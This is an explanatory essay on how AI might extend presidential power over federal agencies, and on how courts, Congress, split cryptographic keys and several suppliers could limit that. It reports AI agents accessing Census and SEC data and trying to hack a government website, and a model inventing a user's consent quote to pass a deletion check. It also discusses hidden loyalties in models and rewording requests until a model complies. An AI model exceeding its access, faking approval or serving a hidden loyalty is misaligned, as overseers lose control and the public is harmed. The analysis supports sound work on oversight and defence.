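The request for accomplishments came closer to what Rozenshtein fears. Three people with knowledge of the system told NBC News that DOGE expected to feed the replies into a language model, which would determine whether each job was necessary, and that the email told staff to leave out links and attachments for this reason, according to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses* reports that Elon Musk,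 who led the effort, denied it, writing "No LLM needed here" and calling the email a check that employees had a pulse. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith in December 2025 that he did not know how far DOGE had got. The evidence shows a plan to score employees by AI but does not establish that anyone carried it out.

Many federal employees never replied to the mass email. The Justice Department told its staff that they need not answer, the State and Defense Departments told theirs not to, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, a close ally of Trump, ordered a pause on replies. The email had reached all these agencies at once despite their separate computer systems. Their heads objected largely on grounds of secrecy, and could do so safely because the scheme was Musk's and OPM had called replies voluntary.

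Other reports describe AI searching what staff had already written. Ivanova (2025), in *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed people, that DOGE was using AI to search communications at the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE*, the Army confirmed that it was using a tool called CamoGPT, which reportedly scanned its records for references to diversity programmes. Punishing civil servants for their politics is illegal, but an employment lawyer, Sarah Block, told Ivanova that agencies could always have read their employees' email and hadn't been doing so. Reading everyone's messages used to take a great many people, and AI removes that obstacle for an agency looking for staff who might leak.

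### A model in the Oval Office

DiNapoli thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong and that the president would gain more power by drawing information up to himself. He proposes a "Presidential Model" that would work as a private adviser, and illustrates it with the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy could have asked it to compare courses of action after hearing from his advisers.

The president would see one screen, the hub. Behind it, several AI agents would each draw on their own stream of classified or unclassified data. They might divide the work by department, such as Treasury and Defense, or by function, such as briefing and legal analysis. DiNapoli prefers several agents to one because an agent that invented a fact about an adversary would not pass it on to agents with separate data. He would use this technical separation to protect the president from the model's mistakes.

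Separate agency systems would hinder the Presidential Model more than TrumpGPT. Every agency would need its own copy of TrumpGPT, but twenty offices could install theirs in the same month. The Presidential Model needs a feed from each agency and would lack information from any agency whose feed was missing, so separation would hinder it until someone connected the last feed.

Connecting AI across agencies could weaken the quietest kind of resistance, which is working slowly on purpose. If an engineer at the loan agency did this, a model that compared the project's records with those of similar projects elsewhere might detect it.

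DiNapoli finds few legal limits on such a model. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of Americans' private information, whether to gather data for building the model or to use it. The Presidential Records Act would probably require the White House to keep some of the model's inputs and outputs, and Congress could withhold money unless the White House kept full logs. The Constitution may also require the president to make some decisions personally. The Office of Legal Counsel has concluded, for instance, that only he can decide whether to approve a bill. It is unsettled how far he could defer to software in other decisions, or whether he could replace cabinet members with AI agents. DiNapoli also warns that a model inclined to flatter its user would create an echo chamber at the top of the government. None of the legal limits would prevent the president from asking the model which agency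 heads were stalling.

### Singular loyalty

Both proposals leave the staff in place, but Forethought considers what happens if AI replaces them. It argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers who may stop cooperating, which spreads power through society. Developers could instead build an AI workforce with singular loyalty, meaning it obeys one person or a small group without independent limits. The leader would not need to win anyone over, and a strike by the staff would stop very little.

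Forethought's government scenario begins with a popular president announcing AI systems throughout the executive branch that will put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it. In this scenario, people refuse before the systems start work, and no later order, however bad, would prompt a new refusal.

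In the military scenario, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that a commander in chief's forces must obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, although nobody planned this.

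Forethought expects pressure to make government AI follow the law, but it gives reasons why that pressure might fail. Leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, even if they have no interest in a coup. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about the law, or when it has only the information its operator chooses to give it. Emergencies leave less time to debate these rules. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more advanced than existed then, able to outperform top human experts and, in the military case, to run robots that could fight. No army has replaced its soldiers with such robots.

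### Why AI agents might not refuse, leak or fear prison

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, the Lawfare scholars, are more pessimistic about how AI will behave. By default, software has none of the motives they think lead officials to resist. They expect developers to optimise government AI agents to obey their superiors, and ultimately the president, unless the law requires otherwise.

They make a similar argument about leaks. Agencies will design their AI to keep secrets, so it will not call a journalist, and officials who realise this may give it their most questionable work. AI could also hide who acted. If an AI agent broke into a rival politician's computer, the victim might not be able to show that the agent belonged to the government, and so would not know whom to sue.

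The Lawfare scholars and Forethought disagree about who will shape these systems and what they will ask for. So far the federal government, as a buyer, has mostly asked for fewer refusals. Hegseth required "any lawful use" terms, and GSA's first draft clause would have barred models from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. This favours the Lawfare scholars' expectation, though the episode concerned only a few contracts.

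If they are right, separate systems would add little. In the earlier arithmetic, separation helped by increasing the number of people whose agreement the president needed, and that benefit disappears when no people are involved.

Partial automation would also make leaks less likely. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, where 20 people using AI do what once took 2,000. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of telling a journalist, a secret shared by 2,000 people is almost certain to come out. With 20 people, the chance falls to 33 per cent.

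Commercial AI models already decline some requests, but a refusal by software is less of an obstacle to the president. Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions will mostly give the same answer, so they provide little more protection than one. An aide can also reword the request. If a model declined four times out of five and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give an 89 per cent chance that it complied at least once, without a resignation like Richardson's to alarm the public. Real attempts are not independent, and a well-trained model might decline every version. Developers would have to aim for that deliberately, by building law-following AI that refuses unlawful instructions whoever gives them.

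Separate databases would still require the slow engineering work described earlier, such as converting scanned forms and matching farms to their owners. But AI agents increasingly do this work, so automation would shorten the delay and leave fewer people who could prolong it.

### How much of the work AI does in 2026

Federal agencies are still a long way from having AI do their staff's work. The staff cuts of 2025 came largely through a paid resignation programme, and nearly 144,000 people were accepted into it in the first half of the year, according to Government Executive's *GAO report offers new details on the workers agencies lost last year* (2026). At the IRS, 26,000 people took the offer, and the agency later began hiring some of them back. The Labor Department considered cancelling about 100 resignations in jobs it called critical, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief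 Says Resignations Cut Too Deep for Some Agencies*. Agencies would have had little reason to want people back if software had been doing their jobs.

Where staff use AI, it mostly saves them time. A State Department official estimates that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. This saving does not remove anyone from the chain of people an order passes through. In May 2026 the Lawfare scholars judged that advanced AI had not yet transformed the executive branch.

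*'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that by September 2026 nearly 200 AI agents were running autonomously at the agency, which supplies the armed forces. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that a month later Rudolf Rojas, a security official at the Agriculture Department, said that having a person check what an AI does was "untenable" after the cuts. He wanted agents to do the work "and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and constant monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and compared the risk to handing a gun to a child.

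Rojas's remark suggests that, in the reverse of the order Forethought describes, staff may leave first, for budgetary and political reasons, and AI may then fill the gap because nobody is left to do the checking. Akram (2026), in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, argues that the cuts reduced the government's expertise as well as its size. A post lost to a buyout weakens refusal about as much as one lost to automation. An understaffed agency has fewer people who could object to the memorandum, but it also has fewer people to carry it out until AI takes over the work.

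AI is also beginning to help choose the people who remain. In August 2026 OPM advised agencies that using AI to support the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, which would exempt it from the stricter risk rules, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM had already told agencies to ask applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders. A program that scored those answers could favour applicants enthusiastic about those orders across government, even if people still held every job.

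The agencies are probably a bigger obstacle than the technology. In December 2025 Rozenshtein estimated that an agent could work alone for five to fifteen minutes, and thought that controlling the bureaucracy would take systems that could plan over days or weeks. A year later, the best agents can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full working day. But government offices adopt such tools slowly, and the loan agency would still need to give an agent access to its files and authority to act on them.

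Agents also do not reliably do what people tell them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Disclosed incidents do not show how often agents disobey without a count of the tasks they completed properly, but they are reason enough to doubt the Lawfare scholars' prospect of "perfectly obedient" agents. Unreliable software is still a poor substitute for a conscientious official, because it may go beyond an unlawful order as easily as fall short of one.

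### Mistakes and records

A model of the president's preferences would also make mistakes, and officials could dispute them. Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein on a September 2025 attack in which American forces struck a boat suspected of smuggling drugs from Venezuela, then struck it again. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump, left to himself, would have ordered it, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. A model trained on Trump's public statements might have made the same guess, and no sample of his past decisions would show whether that guess was right.

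An AI's prediction of what the president wants is not an order from him, so an official who distrusts it has a respectable argument for ignoring it. The official could ask for a signature, and the White House would then have to sign the decision or drop it. This works only where a human official still handles the decision. It also protects least in routine decisions, such as loans and benefits, which Rozenshtein reckons make up perhaps 99 per cent of what the executive branch does. On his argument, the model only has to follow the president better than three million employees do, and even a 10 per cent gain in presidential power would matter a great deal.

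Errors can also hurt the people an order targets without stopping the order, as happened with the IRS's matching program. DOGE used AI to review contracts at Veterans Affairs after Trump ordered a review of all of them within 30 days. Experts who examined the code for ProPublica found serious flaws, including its use of older general-purpose models unsuited to the task. Sahil Lavingia, who worked on the code, acknowledged mistakes.

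The experts could see those flaws because the journalists had obtained the program's code and its exact instructions. When someone gives orders by telephone, as Yoon did, prosecutors must rely on the memories of the people who took the calls. An instruction to an AI system is text, which the system can store with every name it searched and every result it returned. A court could learn more from such a log than from sixty officials, some of whom want to exaggerate their own defiance.

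But somebody has to switch the logging on, keep the files and hand them over. If the model had merely inferred that the president disliked a farmers' union, the log might show a low score for each member's loan but no instruction that explained the scores. DiNapoli expects presidents to claim executive privilege, the right to keep their deliberations confidential, over their exchanges with an AI adviser. The public cannot request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office, so a farmer who lost a loan would need a court or a congressional committee to obtain them sooner.

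## How quickly and how firmly can courts and Congress act?

If a farmer suspects that he lost his loan because of a search and wants a judge to stop it, he must learn what the agency did, show how it harmed him, identify a decision that judges may review, and win an order before the damage is complete. The government must then obey the order. Secrecy makes it hard for him to get into court, and if the agency acts quickly, the damage can be done before he wins.

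### Getting into court

People seldom know that an agency has run their names through an AI system. The supplier may not know either, because government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data from officials' use, as Forethought points out. The Privacy Act provides some warning by requiring an agency to publish notice of any new routine use of its records at least 30 days before that use begins. But an agency that treats the search as part of its existing work publishes no notice.

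To sue, someone who does find out must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. Being watched may not be enough. In the late 1960s the army collected information on civilian protesters and kept some of it in a computer data bank. Activists sued, arguing that this discouraged people from speaking out. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the discouragement alone gave them no right to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not prove the government would intercept their calls.

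The case closest to AI searches involved a private credit-reporting firm, TransUnion. It had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that 1,853 of them could claim damages for the label because TransUnion had sent their files to other businesses. It ruled that the other 6,332 could not, reasoning that a false label had not yet hurt them if nobody outside the company had seen it.

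Under these precedents, the farmer probably could not challenge the search that put him on a list of critics, but he could sue once the loan agency refused him money. By then the engineers would have finished connecting the files. Keeping the files separate therefore causes delay mostly before the people harmed can sue. Organisations can sometimes sue earlier if fear of a search drives clients away, as it did for the taxpayers' group that challenged the IRS.

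Most suits against agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets judges set aside unlawful agency decisions once they are final. A decision is final when the agency has made up its mind and legal consequences follow. Opening an investigation usually doesn't qualify. The Act does not cover the president, so plaintiffs have to challenge the agencies that carry out his orders.

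Government lawyers used the finality rule to defend the IRS's agreement with ICE. According to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit signals IRS data deal with ICE likely unlawful*, they argued that the agreement was not a final decision and that the plaintiffs could challenge only the August 2025 transfer, which had already happened. Judge Robert Wilkins compared this to a police department escaping blame for an officer's misconduct because he ignored his training. The judges sounded unconvinced at the hearing, and the court later upheld the injunction, but a plaintiff with less evidence of what the agency was actually doing might have lost.

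Separation makes this step harder for plaintiffs. If twenty agencies each make a decision, a judge must ask whether each one is final. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin ruled against eight of the civilian agencies that had dropped Claude, but not against the five whose steps she considered interim. If the agencies had shared one system, the company would have had only one decision to challenge.

### Hours, weeks and months

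A full case can take years, so plaintiffs usually ask for interim relief. They must show that they will probably win and that waiting would do them irreparable harm. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. A preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends, can be issued within weeks or months.

| Government action | Request to a court | First order | Situation by then |
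|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE's access to Treasury payment systems | 7 February 2025 | 8 February 2025 | The team already had access |
| Deportation flights to a prison in El Salvador | 15 March 2025 | 15 March 2025 | Two planes were in the air |
| Planned flights of more Venezuelans from Texas | 18 April 2025 | 19 April 2025 | Nobody had left the country |
| IRS addresses for ICE | 20 August 2025 | 21 November 2025 | ICE had 47,289 addresses |
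| Order to stop using Claude | 9 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | Thirteen civilian agencies had acted |

Courts can act very quickly. When detainees in Texas told their lawyers that officials were handing out deportation notices, the Supreme Court halted the flights at about one in the morning. But in March the government was faster. Litman (2026) recounts in *Crucial Hearing on Team Trump's Contempt for the Rule of Law* that Chief Judge James Boasberg ordered two planeloads of Venezuelan men returned to the United States, and the administration handed the men to the Salvadoran prison hours later. Lederman (2026) argues in *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* that senior Justice Department officials had planned to put the flights beyond the reach of judges.

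A flight takes hours and people can see it leave, but a copy of a database can reach another agency in minutes. The Lawfare scholars fear that AI will make more government actions this fast and hard to see.

### Whom an injunction protects

Until 2025 a single judge could block a policy for the whole country. The Supreme Court restricted that power in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a case about President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that Congress had probably never given federal judges the authority to protect people who are not parties to a case. An injunction may go only as far as the plaintiffs need for complete relief, which for a pregnant woman who sues means citizenship for her own child. So if a judge stops the loan agency from punishing one farmer, the order need not protect other farmers.

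The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 nationwide injunctions in about five months before the ruling and 16 new ones in the year after it. The rate fell from more than six a month to between one and two, although the researchers note that Trump was also issuing fewer executive orders and that plaintiffs had changed tactics. Fourteen of the original 34 were still in force, including the one restricting access to the Treasury's payment systems.

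Plaintiffs have found other routes. Barrett described the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, as the proper way to protect a large group. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the citizenship order for affected children nationwide. States can also sue, and they sometimes need broad relief to protect their own budgets. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s historic year of Supreme Court victories* reports that both routes have produced sweeping orders.

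A class action against the memorandum about critics would be difficult. The Texas detainees were easy to identify because the government was holding them in one place, but only the government would know which critics the AI had picked out. A judge would have to order the agencies to produce their lists before anyone could be sure who belonged to the class.

Judges can also set aside an agency's decision for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court expressly left this power alone in *CASA*, and lower courts have kept using it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026). But the power may not last. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* notes that the justices have never settled whether the Act permits it, and that Justice Gorsuch seemed sympathetic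 to the argument that it doesn't.

### Interim orders from the Supreme Court

The government can ask the Supreme Court to suspend a lower court's order while the case continues, and it has usually succeeded. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* found that 21 of 27 interim orders in cases involving the administration favoured it between January 2025 and January 2026. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) puts the share at 80 per cent and objects that the justices often gave no reasons. SCOTUSblog reports a grant rate of 67 per cent for substantive emergency applications in Trump's second term, compared with 46 per cent in his first and 31 per cent under President Biden.

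These rates overstate how often the Supreme Court sides against lower courts, because the solicitor general, who represents the government, chooses which defeats to take there. The administration has also lost important applications. In December 2025 the justices refused to let it deploy National Guard troops in Illinois while the case over the deployment continued, according to Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)*.

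An interim order can still settle a dispute over access to information in practice. The Supreme Court let DOGE's team work with Social Security's full records in June 2025, and no later judgment can undo what the team learned from them. A stay of an order about money does less lasting harm because the government can pay later.

The justices may have become more willing to question official explanations, which would help critics whom an agency targeted under the label of a fraud review. Just Security points out that in *Trump v. Cook* they examined a president's stated reasons for a dismissal, which they had previously been reluctant to let judges do.

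### Does the government obey?

By 19 November 2026, plaintiffs had filed 1,000 cases against Trump administration policies, according to *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026). The best count of disobedience in such cases comes from the Associated Press article *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026). In the administration's first 15 months, judges found it in violation of an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which judges had blocked its actions. Scholars and former judges could recall only a few violations over the whole terms of other recent presidents.

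Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of them, a higher court allowed the underlying policy or limited the judge's response to the violation. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that the administration was "generally complying, appealing and winning". The numbers partly support him, but a later win does not excuse earlier disobedience, because the law requires a party to obey an injunction until a court lifts it.

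A Washington Post analysis in July 2025 gave a much higher rate. It found that the administration was accused of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of 165 cases it had lost, or 35 per cent, according to Truthout. The Associated Press figure is the better guide to proven violations because it is based on judges' findings rather than accusations.

Individual immigration cases account for most of the violations. Pompilio (2026), in *1,444 Cases*, counts 1,444 habeas cases in which the government failed to comply with an order. In a habeas case, a prisoner asks a judge to rule on whether the detention is lawful. Detainees have filed tens of thousands of habeas petitions since January 2025. Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that the count includes lapses that may be trivial, such as a missed filing. Some of the violations probably happen because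 government lawyers are overwhelmed, but that doesn't help a detainee whom a judge has ordered released.

It is harder for a judge to find out whether an agency has stopped searching a copied database than whether a detainee has gone home. For the database, the judge has to rely largely on the agency's sworn statements. Courts traditionally presume that officials carry out their duties properly, but Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) lists 90 cases, excluding habeas petitions, in which judges distrusted what the government had told them. One magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, wrote that "trust, but verify" had replaced high deference. Verifying the state of a computer system requires an expert and access to the system, and the government might oppose both.

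A judge can punish disobedience as contempt, with fines or jail. In September 2026, a Trump appointee again held the administration in contempt over a deportation (Lotz 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*). But the marshals who enforce court orders belong to the executive branch, and a president can pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017.

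Contempt cases are also slow. Eighteen months after the El Salvador flights landed, the full appeals court heard arguments about whether Boasberg's inquiry into them could continue. Most of the judges seemed inclined to allow it, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026).

### Who can go to prison?

An official deciding whether to carry out the memorandum may worry more about prison than about an injunction. The president has little to fear from prosecution. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers. For other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the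 charge poses no danger of intruding on the executive branch. He has no immunity for private acts. Judges may not consider his motives when they decide whether an act was official.

Chief Justice Roberts held that a president is absolutely immune from prosecution for discussing investigations with the Justice Department. The memorandum to the loan agency would probably be only presumptively immune, though after *Slaughter* a president's lawyers could argue that directing any subordinate is a core power and therefore absolutely immune. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would protect a president who ordered commandos to assassinate a rival. Roberts called such examples fear-mongering and argued that without immunity, each president could prosecute the last, and presidents would be afraid to act boldly.

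The ruling does not protect subordinates, and federal law makes it a crime for an official to wilfully deprive someone of constitutional rights. But the president can pardon them for any federal crime they have already committed, even before they are charged. Biden pardoned several officials in January 2025 because he expected Trump to pursue them. Later the same day, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol. A president cannot pardon a future crime, but he can let his staff know they can expect a pardon. He cannot pardon state crimes, although federal officers can often escape state prosecution if they reasonably believed that their duties required the act.

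A favourable opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel also protects officials, as the CIA's interrogators found. Prosecutors often have to prove that officials knew they were breaking the law, and written advice from the government's own lawyers is strong evidence that they didn't. The growing use of such opinions is one of the trends that worry the Lawfare scholars.

Suing for damages is rarely a serious threat to a federal official. A statute lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, but Congress has passed no equivalent for federal officials. The Supreme Court began allowing a few such suits in 1971 but has refused every new kind since 1980. Tax records are better protected, because a taxpayer can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure. The 42,695 disclosures that Judge Kollar-Kotelly counted could in theory cost nearly $43 million.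 However, the government would pay, not the official, and the law excuses disclosures based on an honest misreading of the statute.

### What Congress can forbid

Congress does not need an injured plaintiff, so it can ban a use of AI before it harms anyone. In 2002 newspapers publicised Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme meant to find terrorists by searching linked records of travel, purchases and other activities. Congress restricted the programme early in 2003 and cut off its money that autumn. Journalists later discovered that parts of the work had continued in the intelligence agencies, some under new names. Congress had stopped a large record-linking programme within about a year of the publicity, but had trouble ending the work for good.

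Cutting an agency's budget would be a poor way to control AI today because the tools cost so little. In 2025 several companies offered their chatbots to agencies for a dollar or less. Congress would instead have to forbid agencies to spend any money on a particular use. Spending even a tiny amount against such a ban is unlawful.

The annual defence bill is the most promising place for such rules. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and Forethought thinks adding provisions to the bill is easier than passing a separate law. The AI inventory described earlier rests partly on the December 2022 bill, which required agencies to list their uses of AI for five years. That requirement will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress renews it. Forethought also notes that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons and that the department could rescind it at any time.

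A president can veto any of these bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him. Many older statutes let one or both houses cancel an executive action without the president's signature, until the Supreme Court ruled such clauses unconstitutional in 1983. The defence bill is harder to block. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

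The veto also makes existing protections valuable, because keeping one is much easier than enacting a new one under the president it is meant to restrain. A president cannot repeal the confidentiality of tax returns without Congress, but Congress normally needs his signature to pass a new rule about AI searches.

### The Congress elected in 2026

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will be far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any new law that Trump opposes will probably fail unless Congress attaches it to a bill he needs. The first defence bill they write would normally pass in December 2027, with about a year of his term left.

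A simple majority in Congress can still do a lot. Committees can hold hearings, demand documents and call agency heads to testify. The Senate can reject nominees, which matters most at the commissions where the president cannot install acting members. Either house can refuse to pass a spending bill until the president accepts a condition, at the risk of shutting down much of the government. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate, which has never removed a president.

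The committees' powers are weaker in practice than in law. If an agency ignores a subpoena, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not prosecute officials who withhold documents on the president's instructions. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. A 1924 law entitles the chairs of Congress's tax committees to any tax return they request. The House committee asked for Trump's returns in April 2019 and did not receive them until November 2022.

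Those delays came from trying to get evidence out of an unwilling executive, and most of them disappear when an official volunteers it. Johnnie Walters gave Nixon's list to a congressional committee. Three days after the attempt, Hong Jang-won told South Korea's Assembly whom Yoon had wanted to arrest. From January 2027, an official who receives the memorandum about critics can take it to a committee chair who wants to publicise it.

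### How much delay a court needs

The law can forbid a project that incompatible technology would only slow down, but legal limits usually take effect later. The cases in the table give a rough idea of how long an unlawful project must take for a judge to stop it before it is finished. Anthropic got its injunction 27 days after the president's post, and the taxpayers' group got one 93 days after requesting it.

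In the earlier illustration, five teams of engineers connect the files of twenty agencies, finishing five agencies every 30 days until day 120. If an official leaks the memorandum on day 20, an injunction at the pace of the Anthropic case would come on day 47, before fifteen of the agencies can search their files. At the pace of the tax case, it would come on day 113, in time for only five. If every agency used its own engineers, all twenty would finish on day 30, and only an emergency order like those in the Treasury and Texas cases would be quick enough.

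The illustration assumes that one lawsuit can cover all twenty agencies, that a judge will act on a leaked document, and that the order is the first of its kind. Once the engineers have connected the files, the next search takes minutes, and no court can act in time unless a ban is already in force. An injunction that forbids only the search for critics leaves the files connected for other uses. If the judge orders the agencies to disconnect the files and delete the copies, the next president who wants them joined has to start the engineering again.

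## Could separate systems be arranged so that they do restrain a leader?

Most of the separation between federal AI systems came from agencies buying their own tools, and a president can end it by ordering them to buy something else. Whether separation lasts depends on who can remove each barrier. A president can order an agency to change its log-in rules, but the law that keeps tax returns confidential stays in force until Congress changes it, though officials may break it. A few barriers, like the election commission's servers in Seoul, are physical and hard for anyone to remove quickly.

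### Several suppliers

Forethought points out that when a government follows the advice to buy military AI from several companies, those companies must also depend on different AI developers. If three drone makers all use one developer's model to design or steer their drones, that developer has a way into all three fleets.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its model. A drone force that relies on one developer then has a 5 per cent chance of being entirely compromised. If four developers each supply a quarter of the force, the chance of at least one hidden loyalty rises to about 19 per cent, but the chance that hidden loyalties cover half the force or more falls to 1.4 per cent. Using four developers is therefore safer if the remaining drones can defeat a rogue quarter, but riskier if a quarter is enough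 to seize the capital.

A commander-in-chief can give orders to all four fleets through the ordinary chain of command, so he does not need AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. He can also drop the requirement to use several companies, since the Pentagon chooses its own suppliers, unless Congress writes it into the annual defence bill. Even then, the law would not guarantee that any of the companies would refuse him.

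### Limits on each commander

Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way is to put junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general can use a large force only through them. Alternatively, a large force could act as one unit but need several people to approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

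Either arrangement would stop a rogue general. Spreading the weapons among junior officers might also hinder a president, because he would still need people to carry out his orders, as Yoon did. Suppose he needs 60 per cent of a fleet. If ten officers command a tenth each and every officer has an even chance of refusing, he succeeds 38 per cent of the time. If 100 officers command a hundredth each, he succeeds only 3 per cent of the time. But if each officer has only a 20 per cent chance of refusing, he succeeds 97 per cent of the time with ten officers and almost always with 100. Dividing the fleet into smaller commands therefore makes him much less likely to succeed when refusal is common, but slightly more likely when it is rare.

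Congress could limit by statute how many weapons an officer commands, since the Constitution expressly lets it make rules for the armed forces. *Slaughter* would not bar the statute, because such a limit doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. A president might still argue that it interferes with his command in wartime. If the limit were not in a statute, he could lift it by order.

More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection at home, so the government would still need people for the task where their refusal matters most. The proposal would let the weapons fire on foreign invaders, however, so a president could try to get around the ban by describing protesters as foreign agents.

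Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, partly because some leaders might consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity.

### Several keys

American nuclear forces already use shared control. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, so neither can start a war alone. But the president alone can order a launch, and the officers check only whether the order is genuine, without judging whether it is wise.

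The same would happen if the loan agency required its head, its chief information officer and an administrator to approve any bulk search. More people could refuse, but the president could replace them. If he can keep replacing two of the three until they agree, the outcome depends on whether he can also replace the third.

Cryptography can make the third person's agreement technically necessary. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret number, such as the key to an encrypted file, among several people. For example, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each of five people given one point on the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Using a parabola raises the number of people needed to three.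 A president can dismiss someone who holds a point, but his authority does not let him calculate that point.

This method suits records that staff seldom open. Loan officers need the loan files every day, so the system has to keep them unlocked, and a ban on bulk searches is then only a software setting. The method would work better for a table that links different agencies' records. Austria gives each resident a different identifying number in each area of government. If American agencies did the same and locked the linking table with a split key, officials would need the keyholders to unlock it before they could use it to assemble a full file on each critic. They could still match people by name and address, but they would make more mistakes.

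AI agents sometimes fake approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes a case in which a model needed the user's explicit consent to pass a check before a deletion, and made up a quotation from the user. The company found such workarounds in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored, but a system that runs millions of searches would encounter them regularly. Approval should therefore require something that only the person approving can produce, such as a signature from their own security device.

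### Who could hold the extra key

The keyholder would have to be somebody the president cannot dismiss, and *Slaughter* rules out most candidates inside the executive branch.

| Who must approve | Can the president dismiss them? | Legal position | How a president could get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Yes | Congress cannot protect them | Appoint someone else |
| Career administrator | Only for reasons the law allows | Unsettled since *Slaughter* | Reassign them |
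| Independent board with a veto | Probably | Protection probably unconstitutional | Dismiss its members |
| Congressional committee | No | Veto unconstitutional since 1983 | Ignore it |
| Congress as a whole, by statute | No | Sound | Act without a statute |
| Federal judge | No | Sound for warrants and similar orders | Act without asking |
| Supplier | No | Depends on the contract | Use another supplier |

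The exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* would not cover a board for AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. But Congress can, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. So GAO can audit an AI system, but it could not hold a key that lets it block a search.

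Judges are the strongest candidates because they have life tenure and have approved searches in advance for centuries. In 1978 Congress created a special court of federal judges to approve wiretaps aimed at spies. But after the September 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without asking that court. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005. The law required the court's approval, but the agency's equipment worked without it. A judge who held part of the key needed to run a system would be harder to bypass.

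Requiring a judge's approval would be slow if it applied to every search, and it could leave the government unable to open its own records in an emergency. The judge would also hear only the government's side, and the careful version of the memorandum, a fraud review of a list of names, might look acceptable unless the judge asked how the agency compiled the list.

### AI that follows the law

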